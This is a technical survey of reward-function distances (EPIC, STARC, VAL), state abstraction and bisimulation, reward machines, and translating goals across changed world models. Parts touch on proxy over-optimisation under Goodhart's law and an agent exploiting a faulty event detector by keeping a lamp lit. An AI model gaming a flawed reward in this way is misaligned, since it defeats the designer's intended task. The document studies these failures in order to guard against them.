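Suppose R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is a learned one, and an agent switches from policy A to policy B, which has at least as high a return under R₂. The agent's loss is A's return minus B's return, both under R₁. Skalse and colleagues divide this loss by the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can achieve under R₁. The worst-case regret is the largest such fraction over all such pairs of policies. In the example with three outcomes, it is 0.2.

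A distance d is **sound** if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards,

worst-case regret ≤ U × d.

It is **complete** if there is a positive constant L such that, for all pairs of rewards,

worst-case regret ≥ L × d.

A small value of a sound distance guarantees small regret, while a large value of a complete distance means that some change of policy that the learned reward permits would cause large regret. Completeness also requires the distance to be zero between two rewards that each treat all policies as equally good. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, provided the environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent can reach every state. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

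To prove soundness, they first show that if two normalised rewards are close, no policy's return can differ much between them. Switching policies involves two returns, which doubles the possible loss. Undoing the normalisation multiplies this loss by the size of the canonical true reward. That size is at most a constant times the range, because canonicalising removes anything that could make a reward large without making some policies better than others.

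The proof of completeness relies on the polytope having an interior within its own dimensions, so that it contains a small ball. If the two rewards point in different directions, there are two policies on opposite sides of the ball that have equal returns under R₂ but different returns under R₁. The difference grows with the angle between the rewards.

These definitions cover every pair of policies, whereas the original EPIC bound covered only optimal ones. This protects against training that stops before it reaches an optimal policy, but it is strict. The distance reward and the near-miss reward have the same optimal policies, so a fully trained controller has no regret. They are still 0.63 apart, because a half-trained controller could switch from holding at 19 °C to cooling the room to 15 °C. That switch raises its return by 10 under the near-miss reward and lowers it by 37.1 under the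 distance reward, which is 80% of the range. Somebody who is sure of finding an optimal policy could therefore reject a usable reward because of its STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

They also prove that STARC is unique up to constant factors, meaning that if two distances are both sound and complete, each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. They call this "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the factors, which depend on the environment and the choice of norms, so the choice of STARC metric still matters in practice. If the factor is 10, a distance of 0.05 by one metric could be 0.5 by another, and the two could rank a pair of learned rewards differently by how close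 they are to the true reward.

### Where EPIC's guarantee falls short

EPIC's regret bound is proportional to the typical size of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues object that regret should be measured against the range of achievable returns, because a loss of one point is trivial when thousands are at stake but serious when only one is. The typical size of a reward can be very different from this range, since the reward can be huge on transitions that never happen.

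In the heated room, the EPIC distance can be close to 0 even for two rewards with opposite goals. An example is the distance reward and its negative, with 100 points added to both for any jump of two degrees or more. No controller can collect these points, so the best controller under one reward still aims for 20 °C, and the best under the other aims for temperatures as far from it as possible. With equal weight on all 363 transitions, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.036, and it falls to 0.0036 if the bonus is 1,000 points. The STARC distance is 1, the maximum, in both cases.

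EPIC's theorem still holds here. When the bonus grows tenfold, the distance shrinks about tenfold and the typical size of the reward grows about tenfold, so the bound doesn't change. The range of returns from 18 °C also stays at 46.1. Skalse and colleagues use the same construction in general form. They start from a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add the same large redistribution to each. The construction works in every environment they consider, and for any distance of the same design that removes only shaping and scale, so a better choice of norms can't make EPIC sound.

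Their other construction shows that EPIC isn't complete. It uses the two rewards described earlier, one giving 1 and 0.5 for the two possible results of an action and the other giving 0.5 and 1. Both rank all policies in the same order under any dynamics. Yet with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and equal weights, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36, more than the 0.27 between Path and Cliff, which can lead to different behaviour.

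### When nobody knows the dynamics

The first of these criticisms has an answer. The construction masks a complete reversal with points for moves that never happen, but EPIC includes those moves on purpose, in case the dynamics change. If the owner of the room installs a heater that can jump two degrees, both controllers will spend their time collecting the same 100-point bonuses, so a small distance between their rewards will be about right. Skalse and colleagues strengthen EPIC's guarantee by proving that a bound of its type holds for all pairs of policies, with a single constant for all dynamics. This defence doesn't cover the rewards with 1 and 0.5, because they agree under any dynamics.

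STARC has the opposite weakness. The STARC distance between the distance reward and its copy with 10 points for large jumps is 0 with the old heater and 0.21 with the stronger one. The EPIC distance is 0.61 for both heaters, which is too high for the old one, but the owner could have taken it as a warning before the change.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards with a STARC distance of zero in one environment can be at the maximum distance of 1 in another, even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state. This applies to rewards, like those for the worn heater, that no one could tell apart using demonstrations from the first environment. The same can happen if the discount factor changes slightly, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes.

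Comparing the rewards under the new dynamics avoids this problem. Skalse and colleagues point out that this doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities, since VAL only needs samples of what happens after each action. That is enough when a simulator or the real system is available for sampling. For a robot that will work in buildings nobody has visited yet, EPIC still has an advantage because it doesn't depend on the dynamics.

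### 49,152 pairs of rewards

To see which distances predict regret in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They made most transitions practically impossible, so that each action could lead to about five states. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, some scaled, shifted, shaped or made sparse. They moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps and compared the starting reward with each step, because two random rewards are nearly always unrelated. This gave 49,152 comparisons between rewards that ranged from nearly identical to unrelated.

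For each comparison they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured its regret under the other reward as a fraction of the range, and averaged the two. They then correlated this regret with 223 measures, built by combining different canonical forms with different norms for the normalising and measuring steps. For VAL, the fixed policy chose actions at random. These are some of the correlations:

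| Canonical form | L₂ for both steps | L₁ for both steps | L∞ for both steps | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.554 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.552 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.557 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.756 | 0.873 |

The original versions of EPIC and DARD use L₂ for both steps, so the fair comparison is between their correlations of 0.778 and 0.782 and VAL's 0.856. VAL also beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Nyanhongo and colleagues nevertheless call the improvement marginal, and the last column partly supports this, since DARD comes within 0.012 of VAL when the norms are well chosen. The version of VAL that doesn't average over next states has the highest correlation, but it removes only shaping and is therefore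 not a STARC metric.

The best combinations for the other canonical forms use norms that weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions get no weight. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as removing redistribution. With these norms, EPIC depends on the dynamics and loses its main advantage over STARC.

VAL is much safer than EPIC when the norms are badly chosen. If the normalising step uses an L∞ norm weighted by probability and the measuring step uses an unweighted one, EPIC's correlation falls to 0.052, while VAL's is 0.816. This is probably because the weighted norm sets the scale from possible transitions only, while the unweighted distance also counts any large values left on impossible ones. VAL avoids this problem because its canonical values don't depend on impossible transitions. Its correlations still vary from 0.707 to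 0.873 across the choices of norm, even though all these versions of VAL are equivalent up to constant factors. Without the normalising step, its correlations fall below 0.18.

The random rewards probably favour STARC. Each transition has its own random reward, including the roughly five in six that are practically impossible, so most of the numbers in a reward affect EPIC but have almost no effect on behaviour. A reward like −|T − 20|, which depends only on the temperature after the move, leaves much less room for this mismatch. The experiment also measured regret only for optimal policies, so it didn't test the stronger claim about all pairs of policies.

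### The cost of estimating values

Nyanhongo and colleagues' more basic objection is that VAL requires a value function, and computing one is an iterative process that can take about as much work as learning a policy. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that work.

One fixed policy is enough for the comparison. Its values are much easier to estimate than those of an optimal policy, because there is no search for better behaviour and the policy doesn't change during estimation. Each value is also a sum of rewards weighted by discounted transition counts, so the same recorded runs can be used for every reward being compared. This answers much of the objection about computation, though EPIC's averages still take less. The estimates may still be inaccurate.

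Skalse and colleagues tested accuracy on Reacher, the simulated robot arm, whose states consist of 11 continuous numbers. They trained a neural network to estimate the values of a random policy, then compared the original reward with four others. They used the full L₂ distance, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites:

| Reward compared with the original | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
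|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Same reward with a second, less important target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order but have the wrong values. Two equivalent rewards were estimated to be 0.90 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical forms would explain both, since they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so move every distance towards 1.41. The regret bound applies only to the true distance, not to these estimates. An engineer could still use the estimates to choose the best of several learned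 rewards, but not to decide whether that reward is good enough.

### The angle as a stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same geometry to agents that optimise a proxy for the true reward. Often the true reward rises at first and then falls as the agent keeps improving its score on the proxy. A designer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ can prevent the fall. Changing the policy moves a point through the polytope, and the true reward must rise as long as the direction of movement is less than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. The agent should stop once training can no longer meet this condition.

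In the example with three outcomes, θ is 13°, so the agent may only move in directions within 77° of the second reward. Swapping the gamble for the middle outcome is a move at 90°, so the rule forbids it. But the agent may also stop while the true reward is still rising. The rule also requires a reliable limit on θ, which the estimates for Reacher would not have provided.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distances such as STARC for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards. The name STARC can refer to different formulas, so it is worth checking which one an evaluation uses. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which recovers rewards from language models, uses it for "Scale and Translation Adjusted Reward Correlation". This score is the average squared error left after multiplying the true scores by a positive number and adding a constant, both chosen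 to fit the learned scores as closely as possible.

This score has none of STARC's guarantees. Halving all the learned scores cuts the error to a quarter without changing the ranking of outputs. A learned reward that gives every output the same score is useless for choosing between them, yet making a small enough brings its error arbitrarily close to zero. Under STARC, its canonical form would be zero everywhere, and its distance from any true reward that scores some outputs higher than others would be 0.5 on the standard scale.

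## One room described in two ways: renamed, merged and lost states

The distances in the last three sections compare rewards defined on the same description of the environment. When the heated room got a Fahrenheit thermometer, converting each reading back to Celsius preserved the reward. The same approach works for any change of encoding that gives each state its own new name, and much of it still works when several states share a name.

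### Renaming states

In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) describe a grid whose five cells form a bent path around a wall to a goal. A designer can number the cells 1 to 5 along the path or label them with the coordinates (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). They call such encodings isomorphic because each name in one matches exactly one name in the other.

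The choice of encoding still affects which rewards a designer is likely to write. With coordinates, a natural reward is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent starts 2 units from the goal, but the first step along the only route leaves it 2.24 units from the goal, so the reward falls. With numbered cells, a natural reward is minus the number of steps left, which rises with each step along the route. The designer can use either reward in either encoding by pulling it back.

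Let f be an encoding map from encoding A to encoding B, and let R_B be a reward over B. The pulled-back reward is

R_A(s, a, s′) = R_B(f(s), a, f(s′)).

Suppose that f matches each state in B with exactly one state in A and preserves the dynamics, so that the probability of moving from s to s′ by action a in A equals the probability of moving from f(s) to f(s′) by a in B. An agent in A can follow any policy for B by looking up f(s) and acting as that policy would. Each run in A then has the same probability as the matching run in B, because every action and every result of an action has the same probability in both. Matching runs also earn the same reward at each step, so the two policies have the same expected return. Since every policy for A comes from exactly one policy for B, the ranking of policies and each policy's regret are the same in A and B.

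The harmless changes to a reward carry over too. Pulling back γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives γΦ(f(s′)) − Φ(f(s)), which is potential shaping in A with Φ(f(s)) as the potential. Every potential in A has this form, because we can copy its values to the matching states in B. Renaming doesn't affect scaling, and S′-redistribution carries over because the transition probabilities match. Two rewards are therefore equivalent in B exactly when their pulled-back versions are equivalent in A. Their canonical forms also match, provided each state keeps its sampling weight when renamed.

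The condition on the dynamics is easy to overlook when the two encodings come from different simulators. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) proves that if two sets of dynamics give the same optimal actions for every reward R(s, a, s′), they must agree in every state where the agent has at least two actions. So if an encoding map distorts the dynamics in such a state, pulling back some rewards will change which actions are optimal.

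Rewards that depend only on the state and action allow more variation in the dynamics. For these, Batra finds families of different dynamics that give the same optimal actions for every reward. As the number of actions grows, each family gets smaller relative to the set of all possible dynamics. If every transition is possible and each state has m actions, a family has 1/m as many dimensions as the full set.

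### An irrelevant lamp

An agent in a three-cell corridor can step left, step right or stay. It earns 1 point for every move that ends in cell 3, including staying there. One encoding of the state records only the agent's cell, while another also records whether a lamp is on, which makes six states. The lamp is on after half of all moves, whatever the agent does, and doesn't affect movement.

The encoding map from six states to three drops the lamp, so it isn't one-to-one. The formula for the pulled-back reward still works, since it only requires looking up the cell and applying the three-cell reward. Entering cell 3 earns 1 point regardless of the lamp's state.

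Now somebody adds potential shaping to the six-state reward, with a potential of 5 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. With γ = 0.9, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 has these values:

| Lamp before | Lamp after | Shaped reward | Canonical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 | 2/3 |
| On | On | 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Off | Off | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Off | On | 1 + 4.5 − 0 = 5.5 | 2/3 |

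An engineer looking only at the shaped rewards would conclude that the lamp matters a lot and that merging its two settings would ruin the task. The last column shows the rewards in EPIC's canonical form, with equal weight on all six states. A random move out of a state with the lamp off earns 2.583 on average, and one out of a state with the lamp on earns −2.417, so the overall average is 0.083. The value in the last row is therefore 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.417) − 2.583 − 0.9 × 0.083 = 0.667. The three-cell encoding gives the same value, since its canonical reward is the reward minus its mean, 1 − 1/3.

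Engineers should therefore canonicalise a reward before testing whether the states they want to merge earn the same. The right canonical form depends on how much they know about the dynamics. Suppose that, instead of shaping, somebody adds 3 points when the lamp is on after a move and subtracts 3 when it is off. These amounts average to zero, so this is S′-redistribution. EPIC's canonical form doesn't remove it, and gives 3.67 for entering cell 3 with the lamp on and −2.33 with it off. VAL, the canonical form used with STARC, averages over the next state. If its fixed policy is to stay put, stepping right from cell 2 has a value of 10 whatever the lamp does. But this relies on the lamp staying random. If the agent later gets a switch, it can collect an extra 3 points per move by keeping the lamp on, so the lamp is no longer irrelevant.

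Equal canonical rewards are not enough to justify merging states. If the lamp showed whether a door between cells 2 and 3 was open, entering cell 3 would earn the same reward with the lamp on or off, but an agent that couldn't see the lamp wouldn't know whether it could get there.

### When merging is safe

Ravindran and Barto proposed a definition in 2001 that covers both rewards and dynamics, the MDP homomorphism. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, restate it as a map f from the original states to a smaller set of abstract states, together with a map g_s for each state s from the original actions to abstract ones. The maps must satisfy two equations, in which the bars mark the smaller process:

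R(s, a) = R̄(f(s), g_s(a))

P̄(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = the total probability that a leads from s to any state that shares the abstract state f(s′)

The reward equation requires the original reward to equal the abstract reward pulled back to the original states. The transition equation requires merged states to have the same probability of reaching each group of states, but their probabilities of reaching individual states within a group can differ.

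The action maps let us merge mirror-image states. In the heated room without draughts, the distance reward is the same at 18 °C and 22 °C, so the eleven temperatures reduce to six distances from 20 °C. Heating at 18 °C and cooling at 22 °C both become "move closer", while at 20 °C heating and cooling both become "move away". Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted.

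Bisimulation is a stricter relation that does not use action maps. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of reaching each group of bisimilar states. This definition allows dropping the lamp from the unshaped corridor but not merging 18 °C with 22 °C, because heating earns −1 at 18 °C and −3 at 22 °C.

Under a homomorphism, each action in the original process has the same optimal value as its counterpart in the smaller one. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the values match because the rewards do. If the values match with n steps left, then all states in a group have the same n-step value. The values also match with n + 1 steps left, because the next rewards are equal and the agent's chance of reaching each group is the same in both processes. As n grows, these values approach the optimal ones.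 In the room, 18 °C and 22 °C both have an optimal value of −1.

An agent can use a policy from the smaller process by "lifting" it. The agent looks up the abstract state, chooses an abstract action and, if several real actions match, splits the probability equally among them. A policy that moves away from 20 °C with probability 0.2 becomes one that heats with probability 0.1 and cools with probability 0.1. Ravindran and Barto showed that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy, and *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) extended the result, showing that lifting preserves the value of every policy. An equal split doesn't make sense when infinitely many real actions match, as in continuous robot movement, but Panangaden and colleagues proved that a suitable lifted policy still exists under mild conditions.

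This preserves the ranking of lifted policies only. A policy that heats at 18 °C but holds at 22 °C treats two merged states differently, so it has no counterpart among policies over distances. A designer who wants an optimal policy can do without such policies, because some lifted policy is always optimal.

The reward equation, however, rules out shaping that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. When the lamp's potential is added to the reward, stepping right from cell 2 earns −1.75 on average if the lamp is on and 3.25 if it is off. No reward defined only on the three cells can equal both values, so dropping the lamp is no longer a homomorphism. A better condition would require the original reward only to be equivalent to a pulled-back reward, not equal to it. Canonicalising first has this effect.

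Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, also object to exact matching as "often too restrictive for practical applications". They treat each abstract state as a fixed mixture of original states and require the average rewards and transitions of these mixtures to match under every policy. The shaped lamp reward meets this requirement if each abstract cell is an even mixture of lamp on and lamp off. The optimal value of cell 2 is then 7.5, the average of 5 with the lamp on and 10 with it off.

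But the test fails if the lamp tends to stay as it is. A policy that steps right only when the lamp is on would then usually arrive in cell 3 with the lamp still on, so an even mixture of lamp on and lamp off would be wrong. Canonicalising and then dropping the lamp works in both cases.

Some definitions are much looser. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) counts two processes as related by "policy invariant reward shaping" whenever they have the same transitions and optimal policies. Under this definition, a designer could replace the distance reward with the near-miss reward before simplifying the heated room, even though the two rewards rank suboptimal policies differently.

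### When the encoding loses the goal

A designer can always pull a reward back from a coarse encoding to a finer one. Transferring a reward from the finer encoding to the coarse one requires the merged states to have equal canonical rewards, which is not always the case.

Suppose a cheaper sensor merges cells 2 and 3 into a single "far end". Staying in cell 2 should earn 0 and staying in cell 3 should earn 1, but both now appear as staying in the far end, so any reward over this encoding must give them the same value. Canonicalising doesn't help, because the canonical values also differ (−1/3 and 2/3). If the designer rewards every move that ends in the far end, an agent in cell 2 has no reason to go further. Waiting there forever has a regret of 10 under the original reward.

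In this corridor, the designer can get around the problem by rewarding the agent for stepping right in the far end, so that it walks to cell 3 and keeps pushing against the wall. This works only because the wall stops the agent at the goal. In a longer corridor, it would walk past. If the goal were cell 2, the agent would have to stay in cell 2 and step left in cell 3, which it can't do reliably without telling them apart. Vereecken and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy over a coarse encoding must act the same way in all the states the encoding merges.

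Merging can also make the agent's history matter. Stepping left from the far end takes the agent to cell 1 if it was in cell 2, but keeps it in the far end if it was in cell 3. The current state no longer determines the probability of each next state, so the merged corridor isn't a Markov decision process. Vereecken and colleagues describe how to build one by averaging over the merged states with a set of weights, but the weights are arbitrary. Staying in the far end earns 0.3 if cell 3 has a weight of 0.3, and 0.8 if its weight is 0.8.

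An agent that remembers where it was can recover some of the lost information. If it has just entered the far end from cell 1, it must be in cell 2. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) uses this idea to merge all the cells in a block of a grid, such as a room. A homomorphism would normally keep these cells apart, since some are closer to the door than others. The abstract process records both the current block and the previous one, because the previous block limits where the agent could have entered. Each abstract move stands for a short policy that runs until the agent leaves the block, and the paper proves that these policies combine into a nearly optimal policy for the whole grid.

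### States that are nearly alike

Exact duplicates are rare in practice. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states s and t are from being bisimilar:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

P(s, a) is the distribution of next states after action a in s. W, the Kantorovich distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W measures distances between states with d itself, so d appears on both sides of the equation, but applying the formula repeatedly leads to a unique solution. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) stresses that this distance depends on the environment's dynamics and not on input features. Two camera images that differ in every pixel can therefore be at distance 0.

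In the unshaped corridor, states that differ only in the lamp are at distance 0, and any two cells are at distance 10. For cells 2 and 3, this is because an agent that stays put earns 1 more point per step in cell 3, which adds up to 10 after discounting.

With the lamp's shaping, states that differ only in the lamp are 5 apart when the potential is 5 and 20 apart when it is 20, while cells with the same lamp setting stay 10 apart. At a potential of 20, a program that merged the closest states first would merge the cells and lose the goal before it dropped the lamp. Removing the shaping before merging prevents this.

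The same problem can arise from a bonus based on the metric. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a bisimulation metric to construct a shaping potential that encourages exploration, and proves that the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the shaping changes the rewards, so recomputing the metric from the shaped reward could give different distances.

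Like bisimulation, bisimulation metrics compare each action only with the identical action in the other state. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* calls them brittle for this reason and recommends a "lax" version, which matches each action with the most similar action in the other state. Two states have a lax distance of 0 exactly when a homomorphism can merge them, so the lax distance between 18 °C and 22 °C is 0.

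Rosas uses a distance of this kind to limit the harm done by merging:

error in the optimal values ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how different the merged states are. Rosas suggests starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it once the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error, because further practice on the coarse version then helps little. In tests on small benchmark problems, this gave nearly optimal results while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

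The bound concerns values, so shaping can make it large even when the abstraction does no harm. Dropping the lamp from the state in the shaped corridor gives an abstraction error of 5 and a bound of 50, although the agent behaves just as well without seeing the lamp. Without shaping, both numbers are zero.

### Testing the metrics against distractions

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied whether these metrics help agents ignore irrelevant details in practice. They used simulated robots on 20 tasks where the agent receives numbers and 14 where it receives camera images. They then added distractions such as random noise or background videos, for a total of 370 configurations. In all of them, the distraction changes on its own and has no effect on the reward, like the unshaped lamp. Every observation still determines the robot's true state, so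 the encoding never loses the goal.

They compared five methods that train a neural network, the encoder, to place observations at distances that approximate a behavioural metric. They also tested two methods that use no metric: SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds the training goals of predicting the reward and the encoder's next output.

To check whether an encoder really ignores distractions, they introduced a denoising factor,

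(N − P) / (N + P),

where P is the average distance between the encodings of two observations that differ only in the distraction, and N is the average distance for two random observations. In the corridor, an encoder that keeps the cell and ignores the lamp has P = 0 and scores 1. An encoder that records only the lamp has P = N and scores 0.

SimSR, a metric method, did best on most of the tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP, another metric method, did best on most of those with images. But SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors, and DBC, a metric method that researchers often use for comparison, did worst. Much of the difference between methods had nothing to do with metrics. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard spread, to DeepMDP on six numerical tasks. These are four of the results, out of a maximum of 1,000:

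| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with layer normalisation | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Quadruped, running | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Finger, hard turning task | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Hopper, hopping | 31 | 195 | 234 |

To isolate the metric's effect, Luo and colleagues also trained an encoder on the metric alone while a separate agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next output. Adding the metric to that prediction goal generally brought no further improvement.

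The exact bisimulation metric would be unaffected by these distractions, but all five methods approximate related metrics that depend on the agent's current policy and don't always have this property. The methods also estimate distances from old data, and most of them use imperfect transition models. The results are therefore evidence against these approximations, not against bisimulation as a standard for merging states. DeepMDP's two prediction goals come from the same standard, since they require the encoding to preserve rewards and transitions, but DeepMDP doesn't compute distances between states.

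One of the distractions is a pure renaming of the states, which leaves the task unchanged but can make it much harder to learn. Luo and colleagues multiplied the combined vector of robot state and noise by a fixed invertible matrix, so that each input became a blend of both. Because the matrix is invertible, the new encoding is one-to-one and has the same optimal policies as the old one. Every method's scores still dropped significantly as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation.

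### Rewards over events

A designer can write a reward once, using events that can be detected in every encoding, instead of translating it for each new one. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes one way to do this with a reward machine, a diagram with a finite number of stages. Events move the machine from one stage to another and determine the reward. A labelling function connects the machine to the environment. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines this function as a map from each transition to the set of events that occur in it.

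The corridor needs only one event, "at the end", and the machine gives 1 point whenever it occurs. The labelling function for the three-cell encoding checks whether the next cell is 3. The labelling function for the six-state encoding does the same and ignores the lamp. A labelling function for camera images would need a trained classifier. If the labelling functions output the same events for matching transitions, the rewards are also the same. The list of events is in effect a shared encoding, and each labelling function is an encoding map into it.

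The stages let the reward depend on what the agent has already done. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) illustrates this with a coffee task in a simulated office, where each stage represents how much of the task the agent has completed. The agent chooses its actions based on its location and the current stage. Stages could also record which way an agent first moved, so that a designer could reward it for always going in that direction.

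Vereecken and colleagues use numerical outcomes in a similar way. An outcome function σ lists what happened in a transition, and each task has a vector of weights w:

R(s, a, s′) = σ(s, a, s′) · w.

In their example, two grids with different layouts both contain green and red tiles. The outcome function records whether the agent landed on green and whether it landed on red. The weights are (10, −10) in the first grid and (10, −1) in the second, so both tasks reward green tiles equally but the first penalises red ones more. The outcome function can also record events that don't matter to a particular task, such as bumping into a wall, which then get a weight of zero.

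Outcomes can also be used to match states across tasks that share no states. Vereecken and colleagues call two states outcome equivalent if every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same expected outcomes from both. For example, each grid has a cell from which going left leads to nothing and then going down leads to a green tile.

This is weaker than it looks, because agents don't have to follow a fixed sequence. In another of their examples, every fixed sequence earns 1 point on average in both tasks, but in the second task an agent that reacts to what happens can always earn 2. So a policy that is optimal in the first task can be a poor choice in the second. They prove that optimal policies carry over if reacting never gives an advantage, but many tasks involving chance don't meet that condition.

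Writing the reward over events also keeps the task separate from hints that help the agent learn. In the corridor, the event "at the end" defines the task, and each designer can add shaping that suits their encoding. But events can't restore lost information. If the sensor merges cells 2 and 3, no labelling function can detect arrival at cell 3, so the designer would need another sensor, such as a pressure pad on the floor.

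The reward now depends on the accuracy of the labelling function. *Reward Machines* assumes that its event detectors work perfectly, which it calls "unrealistic in many real world problems". Some errors are harmless. If the corridor's detector fires on 90% of moves that end in cell 3 and on 5% of all others, the average reward is 0.05 + 0.85R, which ranks policies as R does because the task never ends. Errors that the agent can influence are more serious. If a lit lamp makes the detector fire 95% of the time in any cell, an agent that can switch the lamp on earns more by keeping it lit in cell 1 than by standing in cell 3 with it off.

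Memory makes false alarms worse. Suppose the machine treats the task as finished the first time the detector fires. With a 5% false alarm rate per move, an agent that spends 20 moves outside cell 3 has a 64% chance of setting it off by mistake, and the machine never corrects the error. *Reward Machines* doesn't specify which stage the machine should enter next when a detector might have failed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) distinguishes perfect labelling functions from noisy ones and bases the reward on beliefs about which stage the machine has reached. A single doubtful detection can then change the estimated probability that the agent has reached cell 3, without the machine treating the task as finished.

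## A corridor that turns out longer: translating a goal into a new model

Pulling a reward back from one encoding to another requires an encoding map. But an agent that learns about its environment may replace its entire list of states with a better one, and then it has no map from the new states to the old. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what its environment contains and how the environment behaves. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, and the agent can no longer evaluate its goal.

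### Matching two models by their structure

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and sensor readings are the same in both models.

He looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the old utility averaged over that distribution. This is a pulled-back reward whose encoding map can be uncertain.

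The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and if the models are nearly identical, it should be nearly one-to-one. De Blanc therefore adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse), and requires each model to predict the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent translates the new state with φ, applies the action in the old model and translates the result back with ψ. To predict a sensor reading, the agent needs only φ and the old model's sensor matrix. The same steps in reverse let the new model predict the old one.

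He measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

where P is the true distribution and Q the prediction. It is zero if they are the same and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. If P is certain of one outcome, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that Q gives to that outcome. For matrices, D adds up the divergences for all starting states. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

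Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map at the front of both sensor terms, so the matrix dimensions don't match. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.

### Four cells become five

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still stand at the right end or, "stretching plausibility a bit", one step short of it.

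He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves. In the best of ten runs, φ sent the two leftmost new cells to the two leftmost old cells, and the two rightmost to the two rightmost. It sent the new middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496.

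The even split keeps the errors finite. If the middle cell mapped entirely to old cell 2, a step left would lead to the left end in the old model, which ψ maps to the left end of the new corridor. New cell 2, the correct cell, would then have probability zero. With the even split, the correct cell has probability about 0.36 whichever way the agent steps.

Even the best maps predict some moves badly. A step right from new cell 2 should lead to new cell 3, but the old model and the two maps give that a probability of only 0.283, for a divergence of 1.26. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, which all return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always becomes one of its neighbours.

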